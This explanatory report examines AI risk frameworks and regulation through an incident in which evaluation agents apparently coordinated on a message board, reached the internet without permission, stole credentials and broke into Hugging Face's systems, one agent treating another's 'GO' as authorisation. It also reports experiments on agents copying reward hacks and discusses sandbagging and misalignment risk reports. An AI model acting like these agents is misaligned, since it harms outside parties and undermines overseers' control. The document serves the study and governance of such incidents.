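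Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which the makers of ExploitGym had not intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents soon found a shortcut to the proof, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

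The agents' written reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group, though some agents refused. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code, then carried on after taking another agent's "GO" as authorisation.

The numbers in this account are more certain than the motives it reports, because a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material, and they could not question the main model involved. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these terms and to the investigation's scope, which left out the agents' earlier and later activity.

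### Which entries would have prompted someone to act?

A safety team at OpenAI could have consulted any of the frameworks before the evaluation. These are the entries that come closest to the case:

| Framework | To foresee it | To detect it | To stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Map 5.1: estimate each possible impact, partly from incident reports | Measure 2.4: monitor the system's behaviour in production | Manage 2.4: give people the means and responsibility to deactivate a system |
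| Generative AI Profile | Information security: models can make hacking easier | Actions under Measure | Actions under Manage |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risk and impact assessments | Monitoring and event logs | Risk treatment, and corrective action afterwards |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | No main threat without an attacker | Advice on detecting attacks on AI | Advice on mitigating attacks on AI |
| ATLAS | Techniques that an agent could use itself | Signs of an intrusion, such as stolen credentials | Mitigations that limit an agent's permissions |

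The entries in the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 apply to almost any harm, so they would have helped the team only if someone had already thought of the right question. ATLAS is much more specific. The agents stole credentials and moved from one system to another, which MITRE lists under Credential Access and Lateral Movement. The team could have gone through the matrix, reading "agent" wherever MITRE writes "adversary", and asked whether the isolated environment would withstand each step. But nothing in MITRE's definitions suggests that the adversary might be the reader's own model.

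Hugging Face was in a simpler position because its security team could cut off the intruder's access without knowing whether the intruder was a person or a program.

### The argument that the frameworks fall short

Critics can first point out that there is no attacker when the model itself is the source of harm. A team that uses ATLAS or ISO/IEC 27090 starts by asking who might attack the system and what they would want. For an internal evaluation with no outside users, the team could reasonably answer "almost nobody" and move on.

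The Generative AI Profile does not fill this gap, because its twelve risks do not include loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The closest is information security, which covers people who use models to hack and people who attack models. NIST mostly kept to risks for which it had evidence in mid-2024. The July break-in is the kind of evidence it lacked then, so leaving loss of control out of a new edition would be hard to justify.

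Another objection is that the frameworks expect an organisation to discover dangerous behaviour before deployment. The travel company, for example, tests its assistant, fixes the problems it finds and approves the release. At OpenAI, the test itself caused the harm. The main model was also a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule about approving releases might never have applied to it.

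Tests can also miss behaviour that depends on the setting. OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could drop more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one run in 100 under research conditions and one in 10,000 under product conditions. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in 300 product tests is

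1 − (1 − 0.0001)^300 ≈ 0.03

A team that tested only the product would therefore have a 97% chance of finding nothing.

This last objection is too broad if it is meant to apply to everything in the frameworks. The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 both call for monitoring after release. Manage 2.3 of the AI RMF also covers the response to "a previously unknown risk when it is identified", so NIST did not assume that tests would find every risk.

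### Do general duties fill the gap?

Defenders of the frameworks can reply that an organisation doesn't need to predict the cause of a harm to limit it. If the travel company watches its payment agent, caps refunds and can cancel the agent's access, it has some protection against a fraudster, a dishonest customer and the agent itself. OpenAI's account of the incident offers a test of this reply.

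| Date (2026) | What happened | General duty |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | Report and track new risks |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, then closed one route and removed exposed credentials | Respond |
| By 8 July | OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed the evaluations; the agents set up a new message board | Check that the response worked |
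| 11 July | Agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems | Monitor |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the evaluation runs | Shut down |

A general duty applies in every row, even though no attacker was involved. Govern 2.1 of the AI RMF, for instance, calls for clear lines of communication about AI risk. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident were unaware of what the internal team had seen in May, so they treated the incident as a narrower security problem.

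The duty to monitor supports the reply even more strongly. OpenAI already had software that read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but did not run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the system it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The actual alert came eight days after the breach. OpenAI had already studied the incident by August, so the July version might have done worse.

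But the wording of these duties allows the same mistake. Measure 2.4 asks for monitoring "when in production", and ISO/IEC 42001 requires event logs at least while a system is in use. A company could decide that an internal evaluation counts as neither production nor use, leave it unmonitored and still have a good record to show a reviewer. Manage 2.3 is similarly weak because it takes effect only once someone has identified the new risk. On 5 July OpenAI responded to the risk it had identified, but a different risk mattered more.

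The general duties would thus have helped an investigator explain what went wrong, but they gave OpenAI little reason beforehand to monitor an evaluation as closely as a product. OpenAI has since made its own rules more precise. It requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in every evaluation and reinforcement learning run where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor could check compliance with that rule by picking ten such alerts and checking how quickly staff responded.

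### The ten practices of October 2026

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for control incidents, their term for events like this one, in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's controls. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that they especially had in mind models that are not yet deployed or that run with reduced safeguards. The July evaluation closely fits that description.

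| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical safeguards in place. 2. Get staff and procedures ready for an incident |
| Detect | 3. Watch for activity that nobody planned. 4. Check that the monitors work, and protect them |
| Respond | 5. Gather, preserve and study the evidence. 6. Limit the damage and stop the agents |
| Recover | 7. Test and improve the agents' isolation before restarting them |
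| Report | 8. Work with those affected. 9. Tell the government. 10. Publish information about the incident |

Several of the detailed recommendations match what went wrong in July. Operators should limit communication between agents to intended channels, restrict their network access to a list of approved destinations where possible, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Practice 7 covers the decision to resume the evaluations. An operator following it would have had to check that the agents could no longer reach each other or the internet, as well as repairing the failed service.

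The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Operators should set criteria and severity scores for both. The internet access in May arguably met the definition of a control incident, because the agents had bypassed a restriction and the definition does not require harm to an outsider. If OpenAI had been using these terms, the team that saw the access would have had a category to report it under.

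The definition is less clear about instructions from other agents. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" directed it. The agent that received the message "GO" was instructed by another OpenAI agent that had gone beyond its own task. The most sensible reading is that the group's actions were uninstructed, since no person or outside attacker started them. Investigators would still need to trace each instruction to its origin, because the same message from a hijacked agent would indicate an attack.

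The travel company can also use some of the practices, which the agencies say may apply to deployers. Suppose its payment agent is limited to €100 per refund and handles a complaint that calls for €250 by paying €100 twice and €50 once. Under the October practices, the company would give the agent a written limit per customer as well as per payment, enforce that limit in the payment software, and record the three payments as a control incident. It could then look for other cases before deciding whether to let the agent continue.

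Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies do advise operators to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But a victim can use these channels only if it knows whose agents are responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. The practices are also voluntary, so they give a victim no right to see the operator's logs.

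After the break-in, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR would prefer that independent researchers do this work. The October practices also recommend partnering with outside auditors and evaluators.

### Gaps in incident management

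NIST had begun looking for gaps before the break-in. At its workshop on 14 May, it presented plans for two pieces of work in the slides for *AI Incident Management*. One would update cybersecurity practices for attacks on AI. The other would cover misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety.

The July incident does not fit neatly into either. Nobody had attacked OpenAI's models, so it counts as a malfunction, but computer security staff had to contain it, and they were dealing with stolen credentials and compromised servers. If NIST writes the two sets of guidance separately, it will need to say which one a company should consult first when its agent has broken into somebody else's system.

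The workshop report, IR 8621, came out on 2 November. NIST says in its announcement that participants described gaps in preparedness and response. Future work includes monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents and possible new resources for model developers. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its main guidance on responding to computer security incidents. NIST (2025) finalised the current revision in April 2025, and it treats incident response as part of cybersecurity risk management. IR 8621 records what participants said and sets directions for later work, so a company looking for steps to follow will find the October practices more useful for now.

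### The Berkeley profile for general-purpose AI

Researchers had extended the AI RMF to these risks well before the break-in. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, version 1.1 (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), is mainly for developers of the largest models. It keeps NIST's subcategories and adds guidance on how each should apply to a general-purpose model. It comes from the same Berkeley centre as the later profile for AI agents.

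The most relevant addition is under Map 5.1, where an organisation estimates the likelihood and size of possible effects. Barrett and colleagues list factors that could make the harm severe or catastrophic, including "loss of understanding and control of an AI system in a real-world context" and a model's ability to manipulate or deceive people. They also discuss sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability in a test of dangerous capabilities. A developer that follows the profile therefore has to consider that a reassuring test result may be wrong because of the model's behaviour.

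Other additions turn general duties into decisions at particular times:

| AI RMF subcategory | What the Berkeley profile adds |
|---|---|
| Map 1.5, risk tolerance | Set thresholds that rule out unacceptable risks |
| Measure 1.1 and 3.2, risks that are hard to measure | Track them anyway, including the risk that the model's objectives are badly specified |
| Manage 1.1, whether to proceed | Review the main risks before each major stage of development, as well as before deployment |
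| Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4, treatment and shutdown | Use measures such as independent audits, scaling up in steps and staged release |

A badly specified objective rewards something other than what the developer wants. OpenAI found that complex cheating increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced it. Tracking the amount of complex cheating as a risk in its own right could have warned the company before the evaluation. Adding agents in stages might also have helped, because a message board with ten agents is easier to investigate than one with 1,200.

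The profile would not have guaranteed either outcome. A developer could decide that an internal evaluation is not a "major stage", just as it could decide that the evaluation is not production. Barrett and colleagues also left agents for future versions. Their profile is voluntary and NIST did not publish it, so a company that claims to follow the AI RMF may not have considered loss of control.

### Developers' own safety frameworks

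Large AI developers also write their own safety frameworks, which set out the severe dangers each company will look for in its models and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic publishes risk reports under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much more specific than NIST or ISO about actions a model takes without instruction. The first of its three subjects is misalignment in high-stakes settings, or roughly, a model acting on aims its developer did not intend where it could do great damage. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, lists the other two as automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

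Anthropic supports its conclusion on misalignment with eight claims. Among them are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to do harm unnoticed), that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely to be pervasive, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment. It also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or recognise more often that they are being tested.

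A simplified version of this argument multiplies three probabilities:

risk = P(misaligned) × P(able to cause a catastrophe, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

With made-up values of 5%, 2% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If a more capable model raises the second value to 50%, the risk becomes 1.25%, or 25 times as high, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are no worse. In practice the third value would probably rise too, because a more capable model would be better at avoiding the safeguards.

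In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) found that Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the second value. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developer intends, gave them less reassurance. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

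The review provides only limited assurance. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although it made no redactions and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have interviewed staff and sampled records, but would not have had to judge whether the models were misaligned. METR considered that question directly, but had less evidence about what Anthropic's staff do in practice.

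More access can change a reviewer's findings. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so access may not be the only reason for the sharper finding.

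Developers also set the limits they measure themselves against, as organisations do under the AI RMF. Anthropic, for example, updated its threshold for automated AI research after its previous risk report. A developer may have good reasons to change a threshold, such as a better understanding of the danger, but outsiders then need to see the old threshold, the new one and the reason.

Studying a risk in advance does not ensure that a company controls it, either. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the agents they use internally. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, less than four months before the break-in. OpenAI therefore had reason to think about this kind of event, and it had an incident response plan for AI safety, but it has since had to clarify who must respond, who can stop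 a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Harm that arises between agents

Developers usually test agents for misbehaviour one at a time, but the agents in July influenced one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this influence, with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded.

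Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the fault. In some experiments, agents could see a record of their teammates' earlier work, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
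|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had checked it | 34% |

The reviewer in the last row approved only one of 172 cheats, so nearly all the agents that copied one had seen it marked as rejected. An agent may copy a cheat because acceptance looks like permission, or because it learns from the cheat a method that works. Vaid's results support both explanations. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labelled "accepted", but many copied it regardless of the label.

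A test of single agents would badly underestimate the problem. If 7% of agents cheat on their own, the chance that a team of 16 produces at least one cheat is

1 − (1 − 0.07)^16 ≈ 0.69

If the system accepts that cheat and 94% of the other 15 agents copy it, about 15 of the 16 will have cheated by the next round. The first cheat may be less common than this, since only two of 159 agents in large teams in another experiment cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Even at that rate, a team of 16 would have about an 18% chance of producing a first cheat.

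Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the work of six neighbours. One agent cheated on purpose, and the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. This comparison is less conclusive than the experiments with labels, because something else may also have encouraged cheating. In a separate experiment, agents cheated more often after seeing honest teammates fail.

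Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the percentages should not be applied to refunds or break-ins.

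The frameworks have no entry for this kind of spread. An ATLAS user could record a malicious message that passes between agents as prompt injection, but here an agent only sees that another agent broke a rule and succeeded. The AI RMF is more helpful because it calls for tests under conditions close to real use. This would mean testing the travel company's agents together, with the shared case log they normally read. The testers could add a log entry in which an agent split a €250 refund to get round the €100 limit and the system accepted it, then count how many other agents do the same.

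Vaid's results also suggest that if such an entry appears in the real log, the company should take it out of the agents' view and keep a copy for investigators. Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The company should also restart the agents that have read the entry. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure fell to 39%.

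Warnings from honest agents helped most when they came early. In one experiment, one warning reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. The travel company could therefore give its agents a way to report that a task is impossible within the rules, and have a person answer those reports before another agent finds a way around the limit.

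## Does following these frameworks make AI systems safer?

The travel company could appoint an owner for every assistant, pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, test its agents together and still leak a customer's passport number next month. Neither a leak nor a year without one would show whether the frameworks had worked. To measure their effect, a researcher would need to estimate how many leaks would have happened without them.

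Companies rarely wait for that kind of evidence, because they have other reasons to follow a voluntary document.

### Contracts and supervisors

The simplest reason to follow a framework is that a contract requires it. If the hotel chain will share its guests' details only with certified suppliers, the travel company needs a certificate whatever its engineers think of the standard. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the AI RMF as an expected baseline. A company bidding for that work has little choice but to follow it, although NIST itself doesn't require anyone to.

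Supervisors in some industries add to the pressure. In autumn 2026, the US supervisor of national banks gave its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI, mainly generative AI and agents. It has sixteen components, from the system's permitted uses to internal audit. Examiners look at how much damage a failure could do rather than how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than a powerful model that only drafts memos.

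The supervisor does not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to set a separate risk tolerance for it. A bank could use the AI RMF to organise its answers to an examiner, but the examiner would still want to know what the bank's payment agent may do and who can stop it.

### Colorado's legal defence

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company accused of a violation would have a defence if it complied with a recognised risk management framework and took specified steps to discover and correct violations.

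According to IRMI, which publishes reference material on risk and insurance, the company had to find and fix the violation through users' feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and otherwise comply with the latest AI RMF "and" ISO/IEC 42001. Taken literally, "and" means that a company relying on these two documents had to follow both, though the attorney general could designate other frameworks. The Act also used the AI RMF to help define a reasonable risk management policy, according to the National Law Review.

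The duty to find and fix violations was the strongest part of this design, because written policies alone would not have been enough. The requirement to comply with a framework would have been hard to apply. A court can easily check whether a company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the AI RMF has no certificate, so lawyers would have had to argue about how many of its outcomes a company must apply. The defence also covered only violations of the Act, which dealt with discrimination, so it would not have helped in a case about a leaked passport number.

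Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 Act on 14 May 2026, before the Act's duties were due to begin on 30 June, so no court had to settle these questions. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that the 2024 Act will therefore never take effect.

Under the new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), following a framework is not a legal defence. The law covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Suppose the travel company has built a tool that ranks job applicants and sells it to hotels. The company must tell the hotels what the tool is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and its known limitations. The hotels must tell applicants that they use the tool, explain its role within 30 days of a rejection and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review.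 Both must keep records for at least three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and must usually first give a company 60 days to correct a violation.

The law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but a pending legal challenge by xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The attorney general's draft rules of October 2026 kept the January date, with an assurance that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that this assurance does not bind future decisions, and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

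A company that paid for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit to secure the Colorado defence has lost that benefit. Some of its records, such as those on the tool's limitations and version history, will still help with the new duties.

### What counts under the EU AI Act

If a company's high-risk AI system follows a harmonised standard, EU regulators will presume that the system meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, last updated on 21 October 2026, explains that the presumption applies to harmonised standards published in the EU's Official Journal.

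An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not provide this presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the standard helps an organisation set up an AI management system, but that its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires. Dhiman points out that the Act's duties apply to placing a system on the market and using it, and that an organisation's internal maturity does not alter them. CEN adopted the ISO text as a European standard in March 2026, but this does not create the presumption, because publication in the Official Journal is a separate step.

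The first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the Official Journal had published the reference, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, an article on a Spanish engineering site. The other standards were still in development that month. The Commission had requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The delay was one reason why the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The timetable now runs as follows:

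| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added in 2026, and a transparency duty for certain older systems that generate content |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants |
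| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The travel company therefore has until December 2027 to prepare its ranking tool for the EU market. Its ISO/IEC 42001 work would give it a useful start on documents and responsibilities, but the company would still have to show that the tool itself meets the Act's requirements on data, human oversight and accuracy.

Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standard to follow, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. The Commission points them to a code of practice, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

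A harmonised standard has legal consequences, so it matters who writes it and whether outsiders can follow the process. In late November, EU Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### How to measure whether a framework prevents harm

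Legal recognition shows that lawmakers trust a framework, but they can be wrong. Attempts to combine the frameworks also lack the validation that Irigoyen and colleagues found missing from risk assessment methods. Dhiman acknowledges that the taxonomy in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, which combines the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, has not been tested in long-term field studies or controlled experiments.

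The obvious study would compare incidents at companies that follow a framework with incidents at companies that do not. Such a comparison can easily mislead. Suppose careful companies have a 2% chance of a serious AI incident each year and careless ones have a 10% chance, and that certification changes neither figure. Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so they make up 80% of the certified group but only 20% of the others:

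certified: 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

not certified: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%

The certified group has 57% fewer incidents, although the certificates have prevented none.

Better monitoring can distort the result in the opposite direction, because a company that keeps logs and watches its agents will notice more of what goes wrong. If it has 10 incidents and notices 8, while a competitor has 20 and notices 5, the safer company will report more.

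The study would also need about 1,140 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the annual incident rate from 4% to 2%. Researchers would have to decide which companies count as following a framework, which is easy if they can be certified but not for the AI RMF.

Test results would be quicker to collect than incident data. A large company with 40 AI assistants could apply a framework to 20 of them, chosen at random, and leave the other 20 without it for six months. Outside testers who don't know which assistants are in which group would then attack all 40. Because the split is random and the same managers run both groups, a difference in results would be much more likely to come from the framework.

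Even this study would miss part of the effect. The Govern outcomes of the AI RMF, such as a better reporting culture, apply to the whole organisation, so the company cannot limit them to half its assistants. The experiment would therefore mainly test Map, Measure and Manage. It would also measure resistance only to the attacks the testers chose, and criminals may use different ones a year later.

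ISO/IEC 27001, an older information security standard, has the same structure as ISO/IEC 42001, so evidence about its effects may partly apply to ISO/IEC 42001. A well-designed study showing that ISO/IEC 27001 certification reduced break-ins would be some evidence that internal audits, management reviews and corrective action work. It would be weaker evidence that ISO/IEC 42001's controls work, because patching a software flaw stops attacks that rely on it, but training a model to ignore hidden instructions does not guarantee that attacks using them will fail.

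Conventional security also has measurement problems. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) describes an earlier systematic review by the same researchers, which found that standards generally encourage the use of metrics but usually don't propose specific ones. It also cites work showing that hardly any security metric has a solid theoretical basis or empirical support for the correlation claimed for it. A company can therefore report better security figures every year without knowing whether a break-in has become less likely.

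### Counting what the documents cover

Measuring what frameworks contain is much easier than measuring whether they make AI systems safer. The largest count of their contents is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database of 2,206 measures from 47 documents published between 2018 and 2026. The team searched three databases, screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts for suggestions, which produced 90 more documents to consider. It kept documents that proposed a structured list of measures for use across sectors, including NIST's Generative AI Profile and the EU code of practice.

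The team then grouped the measures by what they aim to achieve and how they bring about change, and revised the categories after feedback from 45 experts. It used language models to help classify each measure and compared the results with those of human reviewers. Other labels record who should act, at what stage and against which risk. The travel company could search the database for measures suited to a company that only deploys AI, and find some that its own framework lacks.

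The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the database shows which measures the literature proposes, not which ones organisations use or how well they work. A measure may appear in 30 documents because it works, or because later authors copied it from earlier ones. The team also excluded documents about a single sector, type of system or risk, which probably leaves out some of the most detailed technical guidance.

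Another kind of audit starts with a list of dangers and counts how many a framework addresses. The result depends heavily on how the auditor divides up the list. For example, a framework that addresses 15 of 20 attacks scores 75%. If the auditor splits one of the five unaddressed attacks into ten variants, the framework addresses 15 of 29 and scores 52%, although neither the framework nor the safety of the company using it has changed.

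Coverage is also only the first of several steps between a document and a safer system. For attacks on one assistant, a simple model would be:

share of attacks stopped = *C* × *A* × *W* × *E*

*C* is the share of attacks for which the framework suggests a measure, and *A* is the share of those measures that the company adopts. *W* is the share of adopted measures still working when an attack arrives, and *E* is the share of attacks that a working measure stops. If these are, for illustration, 90%, 50%, 50% and 40%, multiplying them shows that the measures stop 9% of attacks. Raising *C* to 100% would increase this to 10%, while raising *A* to 100% would increase it to 18%. An audit of the framework's text measures only *C*, which has the least room for improvement in this example.

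### The case that frameworks encourage box-ticking

Companies may also adopt measures that satisfy a reviewer but do little else. Dhiman describes a substantial critical literature on the EU AI Act, including arguments that the Act relies heavily on procedure and too little on continuing assessment of actual risk. Voluntary frameworks are open to the same criticism. The hotel chain can see whether the travel company has a certificate, but not how many leaks the company has prevented. A supplier under pressure to cut costs will therefore spend money on what the customer can see, such as certificates.

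Following the frameworks can produce more paperwork than anyone reads. If the operations director approves 60 risk register entries in a one-hour meeting, each entry gets one minute, but an auditor would later see only that all 60 were signed. Writing the entries also takes time that some staff would otherwise spend testing the assistants.

Using several frameworks at once can make this worse. According to Dhiman, organisations often treat them as separate projects, with security staff pursuing ISO/IEC 42001, engineers using the AI RMF and lawyers interpreting the AI Act. Each group may then keep its own inventory and risk register. If only one of three inventories lists the payment agent, an employee who urgently needs to find its owner may well check one that doesn't.

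A certificate may also make managers overconfident. Suppose the framework halves the chance of a leak from each assistant, but the board, reassured by the certificate, deploys three times as many. The expected number of leaks then rises by half, even though each assistant is safer. Auditors of the management system could still find nothing wrong, because the company followed its process for each deployment.

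Some critics still support standards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks establishing AI security standards seventh for cost-effectiveness. It argues that a standard has to settle which components need protection, what threatens them and what level of protection is adequate. ATLAS and ISO/IEC 27090 help a good deal with the first two, but companies still decide for themselves what level of protection is adequate, which encourages box-ticking. The agenda therefore calls for specifications that are "adoptable, measurable, and technically grounded", and closely connected to changing threats.

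### Owners, shared terms and records

Some of the frameworks' benefits come from ordinary organisation, so they can help even if not every document prevents an attack. In May, for example, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet. If someone had been clearly responsible for that risk, the team would have had someone to tell before the July break-in at Hugging Face.

The EU code of practice for general-purpose models divides this work into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (DG CNECT, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). At the travel company, the board would oversee the risk of false refunds and the operations director would own it. The security team would support the director and monitor the agent, and an internal auditor would check their work. That way, the person under pressure to launch the agent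 would not be the only one judging whether it was ready.

DG CNECT also covers the code's requirements for adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and for a healthy risk culture. The resources matter because the people responsible for a risk can't manage it without them. The study finds that the code's measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries, which makes them a sensible starting point. However, it is a legal analysis with practical recommendations, so it cannot show how many accidents the measures would prevent at an AI company.

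Shared terms save time when something goes wrong. If a supplier warns its customers about "indirect prompt injection" and gives the ATLAS identifier, the travel company can immediately search its own test reports for the same technique. If the warning mentioned only "unexpected model behaviour", the company would first have to email the supplier to find out what that meant.

Records cannot prevent an agent's first false refund, but they show what it read before paying, which can help prevent another. They would also make the missing research easier. If several hundred companies recorded each assistant's measures, the date each measure was introduced and any incidents that followed, researchers could compare the same assistant before and after a change. The MIT team has proposed a reporting standard, PRIMER, so that organisations describe their measures consistently.

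Until such results exist, a company can at least work out how effective a measure would have to be to pay for itself:

break-even reduction = annual cost of the measure ÷ expected annual loss without it

Suppose the travel company expects AI incidents to cost it and its customers €400,000 a year. A full programme with outside audits costs €60,000, so it has to reduce losses by 15% to break even, and the company has no good evidence that it will. Naming an owner for each agent and keeping usable logs costs €4,000 and has to reduce losses by only 1%, which is much easier to believe. The box-ticking complaint is therefore strongest against the expensive parts of a framework, unless a contract or a law gives the company another reason to pay for them.

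The company can also test whether the simpler measures work in practice. One Sunday night, it could ask the employee on duty to find the payment agent's owner in the register and have the agent switched off, and time how long this takes.
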